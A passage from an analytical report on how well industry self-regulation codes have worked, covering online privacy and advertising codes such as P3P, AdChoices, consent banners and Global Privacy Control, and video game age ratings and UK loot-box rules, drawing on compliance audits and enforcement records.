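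These numbers fit poorly with the Potemkin verdict, because websites were tracking people less while the codes were dissolving. They are also weak evidence that the codes worked. CBS News' *Internet Privacy Improves A Bit* described the survey as the work of an opponent of new privacy laws, and reported that the foundation itself linked the change partly to the technology industry's economic troubles. Companies that had lost money on tracking, or feared their customers' anger, could have cut back without any code.

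Gellman and Dixon's evidence is stronger on enforcement. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the audits that the NAI's principles required. TRUSTe, which handled complaints about NAI members, was itself a member for a year. It published less and less about those complaints and stopped reporting on them separately in 2006. Campbell was pessimistic before these outcomes were known. In *Industry Self-Regulation of Online Privacy*, she recalls that in 1999 she reviewed the record of self-regulation in fields from broadcasting to comic books and concluded that it was unlikely to succeed for online privacy. She considered factors including the industry's incentives, the government's ability to regulate and whether a code set measurable standards.

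The NAI's revival is better evidence for the theory of regulatory threat than its decline was, since no economic crash can explain the revival. Several companies joined or said they would when the FTC scheduled a meeting on behavioural advertising for late 2007. In 2008 the NAI invited public comments on a new set of principles, which it had never done for the old ones. Some years later it had about 95 members, and its director, Marc Groman, described a much stricter regime in AdExchanger's *Think Do Not Track Is Defined?*. Staff examined every applicant and reviewed every member annually. Groman said that every member had had to change something to be admitted, and that at least two companies had closed a line of business in the past year because it was incompatible with the code. He was speaking for his own organisation, but a company does not give up revenue just to appear compliant. If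 his account is accurate, renewed pressure had changed how some companies behaved as well as increasing membership.

The pressure behind Safe Harbor came from European law, which restricted the export of personal data to countries without adequate protection. The EU had never judged the United States adequate, but an American company could still receive the data by certifying each year that it met seven standards, on matters such as notice, security and passing data to third parties. Companies had a reason to sign as long as the European law lasted, so Safe Harbor did not collapse when US policymakers lost interest in regulating privacy.

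A lasting legal incentive kept companies signing up to Safe Harbor, but it was not enough to make them comply when nobody checked. Studies in 2001, 2004 and 2008 all found companies that claimed to meet the requirements but didn't. The Commerce Department never audited participants, and its most visible response was to add a disclaimer that it could not guarantee the accuracy of its list. In 2010 German regulators told companies exporting data to check whether the American recipient complied. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the arrangement in October 2015, though largely because of US government access to the data rather than companies' broken promises.

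### Do Not Track

The most ambitious attempt at a privacy code after the NAI's revival began as a proposal for a government list. In October 2007 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the FTC to publish the web addresses that advertisers used for tracking, so that people could download the list and use their browsers to limit the tracking. In the version that caught on, the browser instead sent a short signal with every page request to indicate that the user did not want to be tracked. This is much simpler for the user, but it lets website operators decide whether to comply.

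The FTC's chairman endorsed the idea in July 2010, and the main browser makers began adding privacy tools of this kind within months. There was still no agreement on what a website should do when it received the signal. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, formed a working group of companies, privacy advocates and academics. By March 2014 the group had held 105 conference calls and a series of multi-day meetings but still had not agreed on a definition of "tracking".

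Tene and Hughes interviewed six people involved in this or similar talks to find out why. Part of the trouble was that the group was supposed to decide by consensus but had never settled what that meant. At an early workshop, people hummed for the option they preferred, and later the group counted votes online. The chairs could not impose a decision or write a compromise text themselves. Large companies paid more than $68,000 to take part, which small firms could hardly afford. The main advertising alliance attended alongside its own member associations and many of their member companies.

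The participants could not agree on technical facts either. Yahoo's representative argued that a company could separate data from real identities by scrambling the identifiers attached to it. Researchers from Princeton and Stanford replied that the data was still personal if someone could work out whose it was. Billions of dollars of advertising depended on the answer, and the group had no way to settle the dispute.

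The privacy advocate Alexander Hanff thought the talks favored the companies from the start. They could keep tracking people while the talks continued, so they could win by delaying, while the advocates needed an agreement. Tene and Hughes object that this treats the industry as a single body. Some companies worried more about their rivals than about the advocates, and they had reason to. Groman, who represented advertising networks, complained that the proposals would restrict those networks but leave alone the very large companies that collect data on their own sites.

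But these rivalries gave companies more reasons to block an agreement, so they hardly weaken Hanff's point. The FTC could not impose a standard, and Congress showed little sign of passing one. In May 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default, which made it harder to tell whether a user had chosen it. Tene and Hughes suspect this doomed talks that were already stagnating. The advertising alliance withdrew in September 2013. The W3C closed the working group in January 2019, when few websites honoured the signal.

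### From voluntary codes to state law

The Commerce Department tried to supply the incentive that Do Not Track lacked. In February 2012 the Obama administration proposed a privacy law together with a set of codes that companies, privacy groups and others would negotiate at meetings convened by the department. A company that followed an approved code would be safe from enforcement of the new law. The bargain was sensible, but Congress never passed the law, so the administration had no immunity to offer.

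The talks went ahead anyway and in July 2013 produced their first code, which covered short notices telling people what data a mobile app collects. Department officials had kept the negotiators to a single draft and treated only what people said in the room as official, which probably explains why the negotiators finished and the W3C group didn't. But one lawyer found the code so full of exemptions that it was almost impossible to read, and a year later Tene and Hughes could not say which companies, if any, would adopt it.

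The children's online privacy law shows how codes work when the binding rules come first. An industry group can run its own programme with the FTC's approval, but its members must still meet every standard in the law. The FTC had approved six such programmes by the time of Campbell's later review, but few companies joined them. Gellman and Dixon find this unsurprising, since members take on the cost of the programme and keep all the same legal duties.

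States eventually passed the privacy laws for adults that Congress had not. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2020, lets people tell a business to stop selling their personal information, and other states have since passed their own privacy laws. California's regulations also require businesses to treat certain browser signals as a valid request to stop, which makes part of the Do Not Track idea compulsory. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle the state's claims, including that it had ignored those signals.

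## Advertising privacy codes tested on live websites

The FTC's website surveys recorded what companies said about privacy. Researchers can check what companies do by loading a page in a clean browser and recording which companies' servers it contacts and which cookies they leave. The researchers then opt out, load the same page again and compare the two recordings. A script can repeat this on thousands of sites without their operators' help.

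### A privacy policy for browsers to read

The Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, was a machine-readable format for privacy policies. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published it in 2002 after five years of work. People would set their preferences once, and their browser would compare them with each site's policy. A site could also send a compact policy, a string of short codes called tokens, with its cookies. The token TAI meant that the site used data to tailor its pages, and NID meant that it collected nothing that could identify the user.

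Microsoft's Internet Explorer accepted or blocked cookies based on these tokens. By default, it blocked a third-party cookie, one set by a company other than the one whose site the user was visiting, if the cookie came without a compact policy. It also blocked the cookie if the policy disclosed that identifying data was collected without offering a choice, so a company could have its cookies blocked for describing its practices honestly.

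Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites. Comparing each policy with the site's conduct would have taken too long, so they looked for policies that could not be right because they used nonexistent tokens, left out required ones or contradicted themselves. They found errors in 11,176 policies, about a third. The share falls to 24% when each domain is counted once, which keeps large families of sister sites from dominating. Of the 100 busiest sites, 48 had compact policies, and 21 of those had errors. About 98% of the faulty policies got past Internet Explorer's default filter.

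Some errors were probably typing mistakes, such as OPT for OTP, but others are harder to excuse. Amazon's entire policy was the invented token AMZN, and Facebook's had at one time been HONK. Microsoft's browser only searched for tokens on a list of bad ones, so it accepted meaningless ones. Thousands of sites used identical invalid policies, which the researchers traced to blog posts and to a Microsoft support page that recommended them as a way to stop the browser from blocking cookies.

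The researchers could not show how many companies meant to deceive. But under P3P's rules, leaving out a practice amounts to denying it, so a company whose policy listed no types of data was telling browsers that it collected none. More than 6,000 policies left out such required information. The number of false policies was probably higher, since a policy can follow the required format and still be false.

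The faulty policies included those of 134 sites with TRUSTe's seal. When the researchers pointed this out, TRUSTe said it did not check P3P in its reviews, and its president blamed the standard's irrelevance. That explanation had some merit, because the W3C had closed the P3P group in 2006 when companies stopped taking part. Cranor (2012), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, attributes the failure to incentives. Government pressure had eased by the time P3P came out, and most companies that adopted it only wanted to keep browsers from blocking their cookies. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but in 2012 Cranor knew of no public enforcement action over a false policy.

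### AdChoices and its ten checkable rules

The Digital Advertising Alliance wrote its code for people, rather than browsers, to use. Its AdChoices programme, launched in October 2010, puts a small icon on or near behavioural adverts, which companies choose by tracking what a person does across websites. The icon leads to an explanation and an opt-out. The alliance's principles also require a "clear, meaningful, and prominent link" on every page where companies collect or use data for such adverts. A company must stop using tracking to choose adverts for anyone who opts out, but it may keep collecting their data for other purposes.

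Komanduri, Shay and colleagues (2011), in *AdChoices?*, drew up a list of ten requirements that an outsider could check. They took them from the alliance's rules and those of the NAI, whose members had to follow both. They read each member's privacy policy and tried the two bodies' opt-out pages in three browsers. They also inspected four pages on each of the 100 busiest US websites, ignoring adverts that simply matched the page, such as drug adverts on a medical site. They did all this in early 2011 and again that summer, finishing just after a deadline that one of the alliance's member associations had set for 29 August. The summer results were:

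| Requirement | Who complied |
|---|---|
| Say what types of data the company collects | 74 of 74 members |
| Say how it uses the data | 74 of 74 |
| Describe its behavioural advertising | 74 of 74 |
| Offer an opt-out | 74 of 74, two of them with dead links |
| Say how long it keeps the data | 61 of 74 |
| State that it follows the alliance's principles | 18 of 74 |
| Put a notice on pages with behavioural adverts | 50% of 155 pages |
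| Set an opt-out cookie through the alliance's page | 66 of 74 |
| Set an opt-out cookie through the NAI's page | 72 of 74 |
| Make the opt-out last at least five years | All cookies tested |

(The figures for data retention and for setting cookies come from the paper's member-by-member tables. Its text gives 52 of 74 for retention but calls this 84%, so the 52 must be a slip.)

Members generally met requirements that only meant adding a sentence to a privacy policy, but in February only two of 66 had included the sentence saying that they followed the alliance's principles. That omission matters because the FTC's deception cases depend on such public claims.

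The page notice was the requirement users were most likely to see, and compliance with it rose from 35% in the spring to 50% in the summer. The deadline seems to have helped, since ten members changed their privacy policies in the week before it. But much of the improvement came from sites that put a single link at the foot of the page, which is not very prominent. The real compliance rate may have been somewhat higher than 50%, because the researchers could not tell which adverts were behavioural and therefore needed a notice. Industry estimates suggest that around 80% were, which would still leave a large share of behavioural adverts without one.

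*Tracking the Trackers*, a Stanford study by Hernandez, Jagadeesh and Mayer, counted adverts instead of pages. In August 2011 it found the icon on 62 of 627 third-party adverts (9.9%) on the home pages of the top 500 US sites. The researchers did not call this a compliance rate, because they read the alliance's rules as so lax that a link in a website's privacy policy might be enough. But with the icon on only one advert in ten, the industry could not have been right in claiming both that the vast majority of third-party adverts were behavioural and that the biggest companies had embraced the icon.

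The code covers a larger share of large companies than of online tracking companies overall. Hoke, Cranor and colleagues (2015) found in *Are They Worth Reading?* that only 20% of 2,750 online tracking companies were listed as affiliated with the alliance or the NAI, but 24 of 37 large companies belonged to one of the industry's programmes.

### How few people opted out

A Carnegie Mellon experiment with 1,505 people, *What Do Online Behavioral Advertising Disclosures Communicate to Users?* (2012), tested whether people understood the wording used with the icon on adverts. Of those who saw "AdChoices", 45% thought it was there to sell advertising space and 27% thought it offered a way to stop tailored adverts. Most participants also wrongly believed that opting out would stop all tracking.

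Few people used the opt-out. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* analysed records from an advertising exchange and found that only 0.23% of American ad impressions (single showings of an advert) came from users who had opted out. Even if every company honoured every opt-out, the code changed the targeting of only those impressions.

The low uptake of opt-outs is weak evidence that people mind tracking less than they tell pollsters, because only about a quarter of people understand what the icon is for. In 2010 a Google lawyer offered similar evidence from the company's own settings page, where for every user who opted out, about four edited their interests and stayed in, and about ten did nothing. But those figures cover only people who had found the page. The industry also had a reason not to make the icon clearer, since adverts shown to opted-out users fetched 52% less on the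 exchange.

### What the NAI's own staff could see

The trade body's account of its members is much more favourable. For the NAI's *Annual Compliance Report 2012*, staff reviewed 76 companies, held nearly 100 interviews and went through thousands of pages of contracts, internal policies and questionnaires. They concluded that, "on the whole", members were meeting the code and their opt-outs worked as intended. A member that seriously broke the code could face suspension, expulsion or referral to the FTC.

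This kind of review can find things that an outside test can't, because a crawler can record cookies and adverts but not what a company's servers do with the data. Komanduri and colleagues had to leave out the rules on data security, sensitive data and changes to a company's practices, which nobody can check by loading a web page. The NAI's review for 2010, which they describe, found a member using health information to target adverts without the consent the code required.

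Still, "on the whole" is hard to compare with a figure like 18 of 74, and the reviewers worked for an association of the companies they were judging. Some faults also lasted a long time. One member, Undertone, warned in its privacy policy that anyone who had opted out between August 2008 and June 2009 should do so again, and three others posted similar warnings about earlier opt-outs. After the NAI's 2011 report noted isolated faults in members' opt-outs, the association built software that tested them automatically and reported the results every hour.

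### Consent banners in Europe

European law, by contrast, requires a website to get the user's consent before it stores advertising cookies. The website then has to pass the user's answer to every advertising company it works with. IAB Europe, the online advertising trade body, wrote the Transparency and Consent Framework for this purpose. The website shows a banner, often supplied by a specialist company. The banner's software encodes the user's choices in a line of text called the consent string and keeps a record in the browser. Advertising companies receive the string and are supposed to do only what it permits, including in the automated auctions that decide which advert to show.

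If a consent string is wrong, every company that relies on it will be wrong too. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2019), Matte and colleagues crawled 28,257 European websites, found 1,426 that used IAB Europe's Transparency and Consent Framework, and compared the stored strings with what users had done. On 141 sites, the string recorded consent before the user had made any choice. The researchers also found 236 sites that steered users towards consent by preselecting options, and 27 that recorded consent after the user had refused. Of the 560 sites tested most thoroughly, 54% had at least one suspected violation of EU law.

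In February 2022 the Belgian Data Protection Authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 over the framework itself and ordered it to produce a plan to fix the problems. IAB Europe appealed, and the Belgian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. In March 2024 the EU court held that a consent string can be personal data and that a trade body can be a joint controller of it, which means it shares legal responsibility for how others handle the data.

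The Belgian court ruled on 14 May 2025, and both sides claimed victory. According to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), the court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the violations and the fine. IAB Europe (2025) stressed that the court had held it responsible only for the consent strings, not for what advertisers did with people's data afterwards. In *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025*, the complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, denied that the court had annulled the whole decision.

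They agree that a trade body can be legally responsible for records created under its code, even when other companies create them, and this is the point that matters most for industry codes. Establishing it took more than three years, and the corrective plan that the authority had approved in January 2023 was still on hold when the court ruled.

Regulators seem to have changed more by acting on the banners directly. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 countries. The compliance rate, based on whether a banner offered a "reject all" button, rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. Compliance was higher where regulators were more active, and the companies that supply the banners contributed little to the rise. After the French regulator penalised Google in December 2021 for having no such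 button beside "accept", Google changed its banner across the EU.

One of the researchers, Toubiana, works for that French regulator and so had an interest in the result. The study also shows only a correlation, and its software missed many of the banners. But the large rise over six years is hard to dismiss, and the Google example gives a plausible account of how one penalty could affect other countries.

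### Opt-outs with the force of law

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser signal like Do Not Track, but it specifically opts users out of the sale or sharing of their data, and some state laws make it binding. Zimmeck (2026), in *Background and Development of Global Privacy Control*, compares it to a little robot that presses the opt-out button on each site the user visits. Businesses had to respect the signal in California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey by November 2025, according to *Technical Report* (2025), a survey of web privacy proposals.

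*Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a crawl of 11,708 sites. Among those that appeared to sell or share data and recorded users' choices in a form outsiders could read, fewer than half switched all their records to "opted out" when they received the Global Privacy Control signal. The share was 44% in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April.

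*One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a crawl of 7,896 popular websites, run from California in August 2025. Some of the sites used either of two consent strings that the American advertising industry had designed for state privacy laws. About 47% of the sites with each string set it correctly when GPC was on. Compliance may have improved for the newer string, since an earlier study of different sites found that only 15% set it correctly in April 2024.

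A correct string has no effect unless advertisers receive it, and on the sites that used the strings, 82.7% of advertisers never received one. Opting out, by any method, reduced tracking pixels, the invisible images that report a visit, on 57% to 64% of sites, but only 5% to 7% of sites stopped loading them altogether.

In a later audit, the privacy firm webXray reported worse figures for the largest companies. In March 2026, it visited thousands of websites popular in California, each with and without the signal, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026). The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) reports that Google's trackers ignored the signal in 86% of cases, Meta's in 69% and Microsoft's in 50%. Google said the audit rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding of how our products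 work". Microsoft said it opted users out of sharing data for personalised adverts but needed certain cookies for operational purposes.

Microsoft's reply identifies a weakness in the audit. California's law restricts the sale and sharing of data, not the setting of cookies, so a cookie that arrives after an opt-out suggests a breach but does not prove one. A website may also keep sending data to an advertising company that has agreed by contract to act only as its service provider and not use the data for its own business. Aziz and Wilson could not see those private contracts. The companies could settle much of the argument by letting an independent auditor read them.

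Outsiders can learn more about how companies use the data by looking at its effects. For Consumer Reports' *Mixed Signals*, testers visited 40 retailers with GPC switched on and then checked which adverts they saw on other sites. Twelve of the retailers appeared to target them anyway. Another experiment, cited by Aziz and Wilson, compared what advertisers offered to pay to reach Californians who had opted out and those who had not, and in most cases found no statistically significant difference. If the opt-outs had worked, we would expect lower bids for people whom advertisers could no longer recognise, as happened on the exchange with AdChoices.

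Some companies apparently honour opt-out signals only where they think the law requires it. In a letter urging state attorneys general to act, US senator Ron Wyden wrote that many companies rely on flawed location data to selectively ignore opt-outs. A company that can honour the signal for visitors it believes are in California could also honour it for everyone else.

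## Video game codes tested by undercover shoppers and app-store checks

Researchers usually test video game codes by trying to buy something. They have tested two codes meant to protect children in this way many times, the American games industry's age ratings and the British industry's rules on loot boxes, which are in-game purchases with a random reward. Large American shops came to follow the ratings even though no federal law required it, while most mobile game companies ignored the loot-box rules.

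### Teenagers at the till

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) gives an M rating, for "Mature", to games it considers suitable for people aged 17 and over. The rating keeps a game from children only if a shop assistant checks the customer's age and is prepared to lose the sale. From 2000 the FTC tested whether shops did this by sending in 13- to 16-year-olds, without a parent, to try to buy M-rated games. Eight of its surveys gave these results:

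| | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who could buy an M-rated game | 85% | 78% | 69% | 42% | 20% | 20% | 13% | 13% |

For the 2005 survey, the FTC sent teenagers to 406 shops in 43 states. Cashiers asked half of them their age, compared with 15% in 2000. The teenagers were able to buy the game on 35% of visits to national chains and 63% of visits to local or regional shops.

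The FTC's results for the winter of 2010–11 apparently leave out small shops. They list only six national chains, and the 278 attempts at those chains alone give the overall figure of 13%. Given the gap between large and small shops, the fairer comparison is between 35% and 13%, which is still a large fall. The figures can't show whether small shops improved too.

The teenagers also tried to buy films and music that carried those industries' own ratings and labels. The FTC reported these success rates:

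| Product | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated games | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| Cinema tickets for R-rated films | 28% | 33% | 24% |
| R-rated DVDs | 54% | 38% | 30% |
| Music CDs with an explicit-content label | 72% | 64% | 47% |

Sales of all four fell over the period, probably partly because of something they had in common, such as the FTC's repeated public tests. But games did better than the others throughout. In 2012 the retail chain Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game, but sold an R-rated DVD to 51% of those who tried, although both ratings are for ages 17 and up. A general policy of being careful with children therefore can't explain why games did better.

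Games retailers faced extra pressure from their own industry. Most of the large ones belonged to the ESRB's Retail Council. The council sent its own mystery shoppers to members twice a year, according to the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009). States had also passed laws against selling violent games to children.

A few chains sold many of the games, which helped because the FTC could test each chain and publish its score by name. In the 2009 report, Toys "R" Us stood out as the worst, having sold to 44% of the teenagers. In the next survey it sold to 10% of 31 teenagers. Luck is unlikely to explain all of such a large drop, although the worst performer in one small test will often do better in the next by luck.

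In June 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's law against selling violent games to children, which made similar laws in other states very unlikely to survive. If fear of such laws had been the only reason shops refused to sell these games to teenagers, sales should have risen afterwards. In the FTC's next survey, between April and June 2012, the rate of sales to teenagers was unchanged at 13%. By contrast, several early privacy programmes closed soon after the threat of a federal law faded.

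The threat may still have prompted the chains to start checking. Once a chain has trained its cashiers, it can probably keep checking with little effort, and both the FTC and the ESRB were still testing. The 2012 survey also came less than a year after the ruling, so it can't show whether the chains kept checking in the long term.

Retailers enforced the ratings less well online than in their shops. For the 2009 report, the FTC tried to buy M-rated games from six retailers' websites using gift cards, which a child can buy with cash. All six allowed the purchase. Three asked customers to certify their age, but a child could lie. According to the same report, the ESRB had not rated most mobile games.

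### Apple's rule on odds

Most loot boxes are in mobile games. A player typically buys an in-game currency with real money and then spends it on boxes, whose best prizes can be extremely rare. *What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2023) gives the example of a £2.50 box with a 0.0008% chance of a particular reward. A player would need to open 125,000 boxes on average to get it, at a cost of £312,500. Players who can't look up the odds have little idea how much a prize is likely to cost them.

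Apple has required games in its App Store to disclose the odds for loot boxes since at least 2019. To check compliance, the researchers played each of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in the UK on 21 June 2021 for 40 minutes. If they found no loot boxes in that time, they looked for them in online videos and screenshots. They accepted odds posted anywhere in the game or on its official website, but only 64.0% of the 75 games with loot boxes disclosed any. Only one game showed the odds on the purchase page without the player having to press anything.

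An earlier study that Xiao led in mainland China found odds for 95.6% of 91 such games. Chinese law requires companies to publish them, but Apple's rule applied there too, so that study alone could not separate the effects of the two. The much lower British figure suggests that the law made a large difference. The comparison is imperfect, because only eight games appeared on both countries' lists and companies may have had other reasons to stay on good terms with the Chinese authorities. Even with the law, the odds were not easy to find, as only 5.5% of the Chinese games displayed them automatically.

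The ESRB and its European counterpart, Pan-European Game Information (PEGI), also require a label telling customers that a game sells random items. Many online stores get their ratings and labels through an automated questionnaire. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund, 2025) describes an earlier audit which found that 71% of popular Google Play games with loot boxes lacked the label. Some of those games may not have broken any rule, since the ratings bodies exempted older ones. The bodies later labeled some games, but only after researchers asked them to.

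The ESRB was therefore responsible for both a code that shops followed and a label that was often missing. The two seem to have differed in how closely compliance was checked. Mystery shoppers visited the big shops several times a year, while Xiao and Lund found little sign that anyone routinely checked the online stores.

### The British loot-box principles

In July 2022 the UK government decided to let the games industry try to regulate loot boxes itself before considering a law. *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026), a press release from the culture department (DCMS), recalls that the government had found an association between loot boxes and gambling harms but had not established causation. It had also concluded that loot boxes did not meet the legal definition of gambling. Ministers said they would "not hesitate to consider legislative options" if companies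 failed to improve. According to the theory of regulatory threat, such a warning should produce a serious code.

A year later the trade body Ukie published 11 principles and gave companies until 18 July 2024 to adopt them. In its update on the principles, *Loot boxes in video games*, DCMS welcomed independent research into how well they were working. Xiao and Lund tested the three that an outsider could check most easily. These required companies to stop under-18s from buying loot boxes without a parent's consent or knowledge, tell customers before download that a game contained loot boxes, and disclose the odds. App-store or advertising rules already required the last two.

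The researchers took the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in the UK on 18 January 2024 and again on 18 July, the day the grace period ended. They played each game for an hour, giving their age as 17 whenever it asked. They tried to buy loot boxes, read the game's App Store page and looked for the odds of every box they found. Of the games with loot boxes, these shares complied:

| Requirement | January list | July list |
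|---|---|---|
| Get a parent's consent before the purchase | 0% | 0% |
| Disclose loot boxes on the App Store page | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| Give odds for at least one loot box | 59.0% | 63.0% |
| Give odds for every loot box found | 13.3% | 8.6% |

Xiao and Lund had decided in advance that anything below 80% would be inadequate. They invited DCMS and Ukie to commit to their own standards, but both declined.

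The 0% figure for consent excludes games that blocked 17-year-olds who gave their real age. Counting those games as compliant raises the July figure to 12.5%, but players could get into nearly all of them by lying about their age, sometimes after a wait.

The gap between 63.0% and 8.6% is less damning than it might seem, because many games gave odds for their main loot box but not for smaller random purchases, which Ukie's broad definition also covers. Even *Minecraft* fell under the definition, because a player could pay for a game world in which defeated enemies drop random rewards. Xiao and Lund accept that nobody intended the rules to cover this. However, Ukie wrote the definition, so the games industry is responsible for it.

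Some of the disclosures were not very informative either. *Guns of Glory* described its odds with phrases such as "Very Low Chance", which the researchers did not accept. They accepted Electronic Arts' "<1%" for certain rewards in a football game because Ukie's rules allow it. When South Korea began to enforce a law on disclosing odds, the company had to give the figure as 0.045%. At 1%, a player would need to open 100 boxes on average to win the reward, compared with about 2,200 at 0.045%.

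Disclosure on App Store pages was the only clear improvement, and the code may have contributed little to it. All 19 games that disclosed loot boxes in July were among the 68 that researchers had studied before, and none of the 13 newly studied games did. If the 19 had been spread at random across both groups, the chance of finding none among those 13 would be about 2%. Customers always had to press "more" and read through the game's description to find the disclosure.

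### Whether anyone enforced the principles

When the principles came out, Ukie said that companies that ignored them could face "severe fines" and removal from app stores. In June 2024 the researchers sent Ukie and DCMS a list of games that broke existing rules, with screenshots, to give Ukie a chance to act. DCMS later told Xiao it understood that Ukie had contacted the app stores. When the researchers checked again after 18 July, all 81 games on the list were still available, and none met both disclosure rules. Of the 72 games that had failed to disclose loot boxes and still sold them, 11 now disclosed them. None of the 70 that had failed to give all their odds had corrected this.

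After the study came out, mobilegamer.biz's *Accusations fly as researcher claims UK loot box regulations are failing* carried a statement in which Ukie acknowledged that it was "not a regulator" and had no formal enforcement powers. It could not fine a company or remove a game from a store. Apple could remove games for hiding their odds, since its own rules forbade that, but nobody could enforce the principle on parental consent. Some of the companies that had helped design the code also broke it, including Electronic Arts, which left odds out of *Golf Clash*, and Take-Two, which left them out of *WWE SuperCard*.

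Ukie rejected the findings, objecting that the study used a narrow sample, covered a single platform, ignored the parental controls built into phones and lacked peer review. The last objection is hard to defend, because reviewers had commented on the researchers' plan and a Royal Society journal published the results.

The objection about parental controls is stronger. Parents can switch on Apple's "Ask to Buy" feature to require their approval for every purchase of in-game currency. Ukie's principle requires companies to "make available" effective controls, and one could argue that Apple had done that for them. Xiao and Lund reply that a parent who approves a purchase of gems cannot know that the child will spend them on loot boxes. They also found a Bandai Namco game whose App Store page included a request not to use Ask to Buy because the game did not support it. This dispute affects the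 0% figure but not the figures for App Store disclosures and odds.

The sample of the top 100 games covers a great deal of players' spending, but it provides little evidence about consoles, where loot boxes are less common. The researchers expected less popular mobile games to do worse, partly because nobody had pressed their makers to improve.

Later government-commissioned research gave some support to their results. Between September 2024 and April 2025, the consultancy PUBLIC and the University of York surveyed parents and children and played 20 popular mobile and PC games for two hours each. According to Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026), eight of the mobile games sold loot boxes, and only two of those gave odds for every box. That is a higher share than 8.6%, but the sample is too small for the difference to mean much. PUBLIC's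 *Lootboxes* (2026), the consultancy's own summary, also describes app stores that failed to disclose random items.

### Complaints, laws and who enforced them

British advertising rules have required adverts to disclose loot boxes since 2021. Xiao, Deery and colleagues (2025) tested compliance in *Still failing to disclose loot box presence* by searching Meta's public library of adverts for 309 games known to contain loot boxes. They checked up to ten recent UK adverts for each game, 618 in all. Of these, 65 (10.5%) disclosed the loot boxes, compared with 7% in a 2023 study.

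All but one of the 65 adverts that disclosed loot boxes came from companies that the regulator or the press had already criticised because of one researcher's work. The other came from a company that disclosed loot boxes in one of its eight adverts and then stopped. Companies therefore almost never complied unprompted, though this does not mean that criticism usually worked. Xiao and Lund report that Supercell and Electronic Arts kept breaking the advertising rules after the regulator had repeatedly advised them.

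That regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), is an industry body, and its usual penalty is to publish a critical ruling. It can refer persistent offenders to public authorities with stronger powers, but Xiao and Lund found no video game company on its list of referrals. Complaints could still have an effect before a ruling, as when the makers of *Township* and *Rush Royale* added disclosures after Xiao complained to the Irish and Dutch regulators. Xiao has therefore campaigned on loot boxes as well as studied them, which makes the government study more valuable, although he and his co-authors published their counting rules and much of their evidence.

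In South Korea, where companies that fail to disclose loot boxes can be fined and their staff imprisoned, 56.6% of 106 adverts complied with the law. That is more than five times the British rate, though the sample is small and comes from a different market.

A law may do little when nobody enforces it, as in Belgium. In 2018 the Belgian authorities decided that selling loot boxes without a gambling licence was illegal, which in effect banned them. In mid-2022, 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium were still selling them. In the UK, which had no ban, the figure was 77 in 2021 and 83 in January 2024. Xiao and Lund blame a lack of resources, because the Belgian gambling regulator had the staff and money to supervise casinos and bookmakers but not hundreds of games from foreign companies.

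The American shops, which faced no legal penalty, complied better than game companies under Belgium's ban. The shops had an easier job, since a cashier can see a customer's face and there were only a few large chains to test. But Apple has an even more central position in its market than any of those chains had. Every iPhone game in the UK study came through its store, so Apple could have done the checking itself.

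### Changes in 2026

British policy began to change in 2026, mostly through bodies with more power than Ukie. The ASA told companies that their listings on Apple's and Google's stores must disclose loot boxes prominently, where customers can see the disclosure without expanding the description. It said it would begin monitoring on 26 May, with targeted enforcement to follow. This addresses one of the faults the researchers found, but Xiao and Lund point out that the ASA has no power over unpaid listings by companies based outside the UK, including those for many of the most popular games.

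Since June, PEGI has rated new games with paid random items 16 by default. Such ratings are compulsory and have legal force in the UK, according to *Games with loot boxes get 16-plus age rating in Europe* (2026), a May summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The firm expected that the change would not affect most of today's popular games because PEGI would not apply it to older ones. In October, however, the British ratings authority began re-rating existing digital-only games that PEGI had considered suitable for younger children.

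In *Gambling*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Murray (2026) supported strict enforcement of the new ratings. But a rating on a phone works only as well as the check on the player's age. Of the 100 games in the July 2024 sample, 39 requested the player's age in some way, and all 39 relied on self-reporting. A rating of 16 also does not protect 16- and 17-year-olds, whom Ukie's principles are supposed to cover.

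On 4 December the government published the research it had commissioned, about 20 months after the fieldwork ended. DCMS concluded that the industry's protections had "not been fully effective". It reported that 45% of children had spent money on loot boxes. Indie Tooling notes that this figure also includes other purchases of in-game currency and comes from a school survey that may not represent the whole country. A third of parents lacked a basic understanding of what loot boxes were.

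The government responded with another plan for the industry to carry out. It calls for better age checks, clearer information, more awareness of the risks, and monitoring and reporting obligations. Ukie agreed to lead the work and said that parental controls and the new age ratings were already helping parents. *UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the industry's action plan is due in late January 2027 and that ministers will consider legislation if progress is too slow. Ministers had said much the same in July 2022, and in the four years since, companies have been able to break the principles with almost no consequences.

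The EU may legislate first. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. The Act would stop games from selling loot boxes to players under 18, according to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and it is not yet clear how many games would count as aimed at minors.

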